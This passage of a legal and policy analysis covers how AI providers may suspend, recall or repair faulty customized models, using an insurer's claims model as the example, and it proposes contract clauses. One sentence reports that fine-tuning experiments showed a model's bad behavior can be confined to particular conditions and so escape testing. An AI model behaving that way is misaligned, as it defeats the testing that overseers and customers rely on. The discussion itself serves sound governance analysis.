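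This arrangement also works badly when many customers share a base model. A bank and a hospital may have hiring models with the same fault, and each is responsible for its own system. The insurer has to tell the authority but doesn't know who the other customers are. The model provider does, and its duty to disclose failure modes arguably requires it to warn them all once the insurer reports the problem. Article 25 sets no deadline for that warning. A national authority could pass the insurer's report to the Commission, which could then ask for a correction or recall of the base model, although the Commission might doubt that a hiring bias justifies action against the whole model.

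Repairing a model can create new legal work. A change counts as a substantial modification if the system's provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. In Schnurr's example, a vendor replaces the general-purpose model under a hiring tool with a newer version, which significantly affects accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends partly on whether the vendor foresaw such updates. In the insurer's case, moving the adapter to a corrected base could mean assessing the whole hiring system again before anyone can use it.

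The insurer can avoid much of that delay by describing likely repairs in its first assessment, as device makers do in the change control plans they submit to FDA. For example, it could state that it may move its adapter to a corrected version of the same base if changing only the name on an application changes the score by no more than 1%. The plan should also cover connected systems. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system's risk scores set the alarm thresholds for another. A planned update that makes the scores more accurate could make the alarms worse, even if nobody changes the alarm system. If its hiring scores also decide who gets an interview slot first, the insurer should test the scheduling software with the repaired model before switching either back on.

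## What revocation rights contracts reserve and which they should

For most customized models, including the insurer's claims model, no law sets out when the provider may switch them off, so a customer's protection depends mainly on its contract. Standard contracts give the provider wide powers against a customer who breaks the rules, but offer very little to one who has done nothing wrong and depends on a faulty model.

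### What five providers' terms allow

The table compares standard business terms, though a large customer may negotiate better ones. OpenAI's row follows its 2025 services agreement. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, dates the current version to January 1, 2026 in its entry *OpenAI Business Terms*, and the clauses quoted there match the 2025 text. Anthropic's row follows its *Commercial Terms of Service*, which ConductAtlas' *Provision record* dates to June 17, 2025.

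The notice period in Google's row comes from Google (2026), a set of cloud terms filed for British public-sector buyers. The rule on weights in that row comes from Zenn's *Googleの利用規約(AI/MLサービス)*, a 2024 blog post that quotes Google's AI terms. The rest of the row and the rows for Amazon and Microsoft follow the companies' general cloud terms as of 2025.

| Provider | Grounds for suspension | Notice | Scope | Refunds and liability | Fine-tuned weights |
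|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Legal requirement, breach by the customer, or a "Security Emergency" | Tries to warn first, but can act without warning | The customer's access, kept narrow in an emergency where possible | Fees usually non-refundable; cap of 12 months' fees | No clause |
| Anthropic | Risk to a service, misuse, legal ban, a large rise in cost, or a vendor's cutoff | Tries to give written notice | Any or all services | No liability for a suspension; otherwise 12 months' fees | No clause |
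| Google | Misuse, security threats, legal requirement, non-payment | Can suspend at once; 12 months before ending a service, with exceptions | All or part of a service | Cap of 12 months' fees | Only the customer can use them |
| Amazon | Security risk, risk to other customers, possible liability, fraud, breach | Can suspend at once on notice; 12 months before ending a major feature, with exceptions | Any or all services | Cap of 12 months' fees for that service | Private to the customer |
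| Microsoft | Breach of its usage rules, non-payment | Reasonable notice unless it must act at once | No wider than reasonably necessary | Cap of 12 months' fees | Only the customer can use them; they can outlast the base model |

None of these grounds is explicitly a fault in the model. OpenAI's "Security Emergency" comes closest, but OpenAI defines it as use by the customer or its users that could cause a security risk, a credible risk of harm, or liability. If the base model made the insurer's derivative underpay claims, OpenAI could argue that the insurer's use was causing harm. But the wording is a poor fit for a base model fault, because OpenAI promises to help restore access once the customer "has resolved the condition", and the insurer can't repair a base model.

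OpenAI used to have a clearer power to suspend access. Its November 2023 terms, archived as *Business terms* (2023), let it do so to prevent a "credible risk of harm" to anyone, whoever had caused the risk. That would have covered risks from a faulty base model.

Anthropic can suspend a service if it reasonably believes there is "a risk to or attack on" it. A court might interpret this broadly enough to cover a model that gives harmful answers, but the phrase more naturally describes hacking or an outage. Anthropic can also suspend access for a reason unrelated to safety, if the service has become much more expensive to provide.

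Google's recent changes to its terms mostly concern customers' behavior. In October 2024 Google Cloud added a "Generative AI Safety and Abuse" section to its suspension terms. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Google added bad faith and a reasonable fear of non-payment to the grounds on which it can act. Google's closest provision to one on model faults lets it skip the 12 months' notice for ending a service to deal with a "material security risk". OpenAI's notice periods for retiring models have a similar exception for safety.

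### What a customer can claim after a fault

OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation, but not that "defects will be corrected". If an update materially reduces what a service can do, OpenAI will notify the customer. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, and must give 30 days' notice if it does. A customer that has just lost its claims model would probably spend those five days looking for a replacement.

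Money is also hard to recover. Suppose the insurer pays its provider $60,000 a year and a ten-day suspension costs it $300,000 in overtime for adjusters (both figures are invented). Even if the insurer won its case, a cap of 12 months' fees would leave it $240,000 short. OpenAI and Anthropic also exclude most indirect losses, so the insurer might recover only ten days' fees, about $1,640. Under Anthropic's terms, it would get nothing for the suspension itself. OpenAI's agreement excuses failures caused by government action, so an order like the one against Fable 5 would leave OpenAI's customers without a claim for damages.

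OpenAI's *Service credit terms* also let the company suspend or cancel a prepaid balance when it ends a customer's access under the main agreement.

Better terms are possible, at least for a powerful buyer. The US government version of OpenAI's agreement, approved in April 2026, gives agencies several protections that a small insurer buying online doesn't get. It removes breach of contract as a ground for suspending the service, and a suspension can last only as long as "reasonably necessary". If OpenAI discontinues a service, the agency gets back the unused part of its fees. OpenAI also has to keep performing the contract during a dispute.

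OpenAI's standard agreement includes a sensible recall procedure, but only for intellectual property. If someone is likely to claim that a service infringes their rights, OpenAI must first try to buy the customer the right to continue using it, or else replace or modify it. OpenAI can end the contract only if neither is commercially practicable, and must then refund prepaid amounts for unused services. The same steps would suit a model that underpays claims, except that OpenAI would try to repair the model instead of buying a license.

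Neither OpenAI's agreement nor its *Service terms* (2026), last updated on November 13, explains what happens to fine-tuned weights. When a contract ends, OpenAI deletes the customer's inputs and outputs within 30 days, but these don't include the weights. However, the service terms let OpenAI remove custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users adapt with instructions and files) at any time, for any reason, without notice.

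Some hosts let customers download the weights. The *Service Terms of Use* of Thinking Machines, an AI company that offers fine-tuning, refer to fine-tuned models that customers download and use in their own environment. With a downloaded copy, the insurer could keep using its model if the host shut down. But if the host found a fault in the model, it couldn't retract that copy and would have to ask the insurer to stop using it.

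### Nayara Energy and Microsoft

In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other workplace services for Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. The EU had sanctioned Nayara a few days earlier.

Nayara asked the Delhi High Court to restore its access. It complained that Microsoft had acted without warning and locked it out of its own data, although Nayara had paid for its licenses. It also argued that neither US nor Indian law required the cutoff, and that Microsoft was relying on its own reading of European rules.

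Microsoft said publicly that it was talking with the EU about keeping the service running. It had reason to be careful, because a company with large European operations risks penalties for supplying a sanctioned firm. Microsoft restored the service about a week after cutting it off, before the court had decided the case.

Both positions were reasonable, so the words "required by law" protect a customer less than they appear to. OpenAI can suspend a customer if the law requires it, while Anthropic needs only a reasonable belief that the law prohibits the service. Neither company has to identify the law or the country. A better clause would require the provider to name the rule it is relying on and to let the customer export its data during the suspension unless that rule forbids it. Nayara could then have kept using its records while it disputed the interpretation.

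### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The US Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026 after the two failed to agree on limits to the military's use of Claude. Anthropic sued in March, and part of the case concerned whether it could interfere with a model the military was already using.

The government argued in its filings that Anthropic might disable its technology or change the model's behavior before or during military operations if it thought the department was crossing the company's own limits. Anthropic denied in a sworn declaration that it had the access to do this. It said that there was no back door or remote kill switch, that its staff couldn't log into the department's systems to alter a model during an operation, and that changes would need approval from the government and its cloud provider.

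If the declaration is accurate, Anthropic couldn't have switched off a running model. The government's concern about altered behavior is harder to dismiss, because a supplier can build a change into the next version, and the customer may approve that version without noticing the change. Testing each version before approving it reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the fine-tuning experiments showed that a model's bad behavior can be limited to particular conditions.

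The insurer is in the opposite position, because its provider can change or stop the claims model within minutes. A right to approve every change would protect the insurer against interference, but would also let it keep a faulty model running while policyholders lost money. A better arrangement for a hosted model lets the provider act first but requires it to justify the action soon afterward.

### When a suspension does less harm than the fault

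Suspending a faulty model is justified when the fallback would do less harm during the repair than the model would. The numbers in this comparison are invented.

Suppose a customized model answers 10,000 queries a day, and a fault in it harms someone in one query out of 5,000. The repair will take ten days. If the host leaves the model on during the repair, it will answer 100,000 queries and harm 20 people. The fallback harms someone in one query out of 2,000, so switching to it would harm 50. Leaving the faulty model on is therefore better if each failure does equal harm.

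That assumption often fails. The general rule is to keep the model running only if

model's failure rate × harm per failure < fallback's failure rate × harm per failure

The fallback fails 2.5 times as often as the model here, so the host should suspend the model if each model failure does more than 2.5 times as much harm as a fallback failure. Suppose a fallback failure delays a payment by a week, while a model failure leaves a seriously injured person without treatment. If going without treatment is ten times as bad as the delay, the model's failures do as much harm as 200 delayed payments, while the fallback causes only 50.

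Harm that spreads can also reverse the result. Suppose the model harms two people on the first day, and the number grows by 25% a day as dishonest claimants share a trick for exploiting it. Over ten days it would harm about 67 people, more than the fallback's 50. Switching to the fallback after the fifth day would lower the total to about 41, because until then the model harms fewer people per day than the fallback. A host rarely knows the growth rate in advance, so it should repeat the comparison every day.

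A partial suspension may be better than suspending the whole model or leaving it fully in service. If injury claims make up 10% of the queries but account for 16 of the 20 harms, the host can send only those claims to the fallback. The fallback would then harm about five people and the model four, about nine in total.

The failure rate is uncertain. If the host estimated one in 5,000 from three failures in 15,000 test claims, the true rate could plausibly be between about one in 24,000 and one in 1,700. Over the ten days, failures at those rates would harm between 4 and 58 people, and the upper figure would justify the suspension. A host with so little evidence should test more claims that day before deciding, unless the possible harm is severe.

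Counting harms also ignores who suffers them. Twenty underpayments that all fall on one ethnic group are worse than 20 scattered at random, and may be illegal whatever the fallback would do. The customer's contract should therefore treat unlawful discrimination as a separate reason to act.

### Agreeing the powers in advance

O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to agree corrections with customers in advance. They note that acting on a danger can damage a developer's reputation and expose it to lawsuits. A contract can reduce the legal risk, and it also lets the customer negotiate the terms before anything goes wrong.

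The ten clauses below are proposed for the insurer's contract, and the numbers in them are invented. If the insurer contracts with OpenAI, it should put them in a signed order form, which takes priority over the other documents in OpenAI's agreement and is mostly unaffected by later changes to the standard terms. The newer service terms include a clause giving those terms priority over a customer's "Agreement", so the order form should state that its recall clauses come first.

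### Triggers and graded responses

The first clause lists the events that allow the provider to restrict a model for which the customer isn't to blame:

- Tests show serious errors in more than one claim out of 2,000.
- The model treats similar claimants differently for a reason the law forbids.
- A credible report shows that the fault could cause serious physical or financial harm.
- A law or an official order, which the provider must name, requires the restriction.

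Higher running costs and a wish to sell a newer model aren't on the list of grounds for revocation. The contract could grade faults in safeguards on a severity scale like the one Anthropic has proposed for jailbreaks.

A provider would object that a contract can't list faults nobody has seen, so the provider might discover a new kind of danger and have no right to act on it. The third trigger is broad for that reason, but a provider that relies on it alone should have to produce test results within 72 hours or restore the model.

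The second clause requires the provider to use the least disruptive measure that brings the harm below the agreed limit. The provider would first try a filter or a partial restriction, then return to an earlier version, then suspend the one derivative. It could suspend the insurer's whole account only if a fault affected everything in it. Law Insider's *Common use of Emergency Security Issues Clause in Contracts* reproduces an older Google clause on misuse that limited a suspension to "the minimum extent required" and the minimum duration. A clause on faults could use the same wording.

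A provider may hesitate when it should act, for fear that a court will decide months later that a gentler measure would have worked. The contract should therefore make what the provider knew at the time the standard for judging its decision. It should also allow the provider to start with a full suspension when a failure could kill someone.

### Notice and evidence

The third clause bases the notice period on how dangerous the fault is. The insurer might get 30 days' notice for a moderate fault and 24 hours' for a serious one. In an emergency the provider could act before giving notice, but would have to phone a named person at the insurer within an hour. The clause requires a phone call because a claims department could miss emails and website banners, as DigiCert's customers did.

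Customers have good reason to distrust emergency exceptions, since a provider could call almost anything an emergency. The contract can limit misuse by making an emergency suspension expire after seven days unless the provider has supplied its evidence. A provider may need to withhold the details of a security flaw until the flaw is fixed, but it could still tell the insurer at once which kinds of claim are affected and when the fault began.

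The fourth clause sets out that evidence. The provider should hand over the failed test cases, the number of cases it tested, the base model's results on the same cases, and the dates the faulty version ran. An insurer that reports a fault should supply the equivalent from its own records, such as complaints and corrected payments.

A customer suspended without evidence may not know the reason. In April 2026 Anthropic cut off a company with more than 60 Claude accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026). The company complained that it had received no explanation and could appeal only through an online form. Anthropic later restored its access, and the suspension was apparently a false positive from an automated system. That case concerned suspected misuse, but an automated test for model faults would sometimes be wrong too.

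A provider can't always share everything, because failed cases from a hospital may contain patients' records, and disclosing a working attack on a shared base model would endanger other customers. The provider could give the insurer only the failures of its own derivative and show the rest to an outside expert who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

### Independent review

The fifth clause gives either side the right to a decision from that expert within five business days. The ordinary procedures are too slow for a ten-day repair, because OpenAI's agreement allows 60 days for informal talks before arbitration and Anthropic's allows 45. Anthropic's terms let either side ask a court for an urgent order. OpenAI's agreement allows this only for abuse of its services and infringement of intellectual property, so a customer that wanted its model back might have to go through arbitration.

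The expert would check whether a trigger had occurred, whether a gentler measure would have worked, and whether the provider had tested the repair. Providers would strongly resist letting an outsider force them to run a model they considered dangerous. Their objection would be reasonable because, as in the DigiCert case, the people most at risk wouldn't be part of the proceedings. The expert should be able to award money for an unjustified suspension, but should order the model back on only when the alleged harm is small and reversible.

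The provider also shouldn't choose the expert alone, since an expert who depends on the provider for work may be reluctant to rule against it. The two sides could agree on three experts when they sign the contract and use whichever is available first.

### Fallbacks, saved versions and migration

The sixth clause requires a fallback that both sides have tested. Twice a year, the insurer would run a day's claims through the fallback and compare the results with the customized model's. The comparison between 20 harms and 50 requires a measured failure rate for the fallback.

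The insurer may object to paying for a fallback it might never use, and the cost can be large. At ten minutes a claim, 10,000 claims a day would require more than 200 full-time adjusters. It would be cheaper to use a second AI model for simple claims and have adjusters handle only injuries and large payments. For low-risk work, such as sorting internal mail, the parties could agree that the fallback is to wait.

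The seventh clause should require the provider to keep the training file, the last version that passed its tests, the faulty version and the job records for two years after a recall. Without the faulty version, nobody could later check how it would have treated a disputed claim. OpenAI's standard agreement already allows exceptions to its 30-day deletion rule if the customer agrees in writing, so this clause wouldn't require changing that rule.

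Keeping files for longer conflicts with privacy, because the training file describes real people's accidents and injuries. The insurer could keep the file and give the provider a fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The provider would keep only the weights and records, and could use the fingerprint to check that the insurer later supplied the right file. Weights can also retain personal details, so the provider should store them offline and let only investigators use them.

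Under the eighth clause, if the provider can't repair the model within 30 days, it must help the insurer move. It would export the training file, prompts and stored answers in common formats, and retrain the insurer's model on another suitable base at no charge. For a moderate fault, it would also keep the old model available for comparison until the insurer finished testing the new one.

The insurer might also want the weights. The provider should export an adapter if it was trained on an open model, but needn't hand over a full copy of a private one. It could require the insurer to register where the model runs and to stop using it if either side finds a serious fault. That promise is weaker than the provider's ability to turn off a model on its own servers, and a provider might reasonably refuse to export a model used for dangerous work.

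### Compensation that doesn't discourage a recall

The ninth clause covers compensation. The insurer should at least get back its fees for the days when it had no working model, including any unused part of a prepaid balance. It should also get a share of the fallback's extra cost. Each side would pay for the faults it caused, as with the two makers of an ambulance, and if both contributed, the expert would divide the cost.

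Requiring providers to compensate customers for suspensions could make people less safe. If a provider owes $30,000 for each day it switches a faulty model off and nothing for each day it leaves the model on, it will be tempted to leave the model on. Anthropic's refusal to accept liability for suspensions avoids that temptation, but it leaves the customer to pay for the provider's mistake.

The contract can avoid both problems by attaching the payment to the fault. The provider would owe the same daily amount from the first credible report until it had repaired the model, whether the model was on or off. Suspending the model would then cost the provider nothing extra, and repairing it quickly would save money. Payment should start from the report rather than from the provider's confirmation of the fault, because a provider could delay confirmation, much as a car maker can delay deciding that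 a car has a defect.

Providers would still want a limit on what they pay. One faulty base model could lead to claims from hundreds of customers on the same day, and unlimited payments could bankrupt a small host. A limit of two or three years' fees would give the insurer more than the usual limit of 12 months' fees while keeping the total predictable, and the customer could insure losses above the limit.

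### Duties to the customer's own clients

The insurer may let smaller insurers use its claims model through its own software. OpenAI's agreement gives outsiders no rights, and these smaller insurers have no contract with the provider, which may not know who they are. The tenth clause therefore makes the insurer responsible for passing a recall on to them.

The insurer would keep a current list of these clients and forward any serious notice within 24 hours. It would identify the claims that the faulty version decided and notify the policyholders who lost money. It would also send the provider a summary of its clients' complaints, since the provider might not otherwise know that the fault was affecting people outside the insurer.

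Providers already pass some duties on to their customers. Anthropic, for example, requires customers to tell their users to check factual statements in the model's answers before relying on them. A duty to forward recall notices would be more specific and probably more useful, because the notices would reach users when they need to act.

The insurer has a serious reason to resist telling policyholders that a faulty model handled their claims. The letter could lead to hundreds of lawsuits, including some from people who were paid correctly. The contract could let the insurer check the affected claims first, with a deadline of perhaps 60 days, and write only to the policyholders it underpaid. It shouldn't have that option when someone could still avoid harm by acting, for example by seeking treatment for which they were wrongly denied coverage.

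The insurer also has to change its contracts with its own clients. If it has promised them uninterrupted service, a justified suspension by the provider will put it in breach. It should reserve the same right to suspend the model, on the same triggers, in every new client contract, and add the clause to older contracts at renewal.
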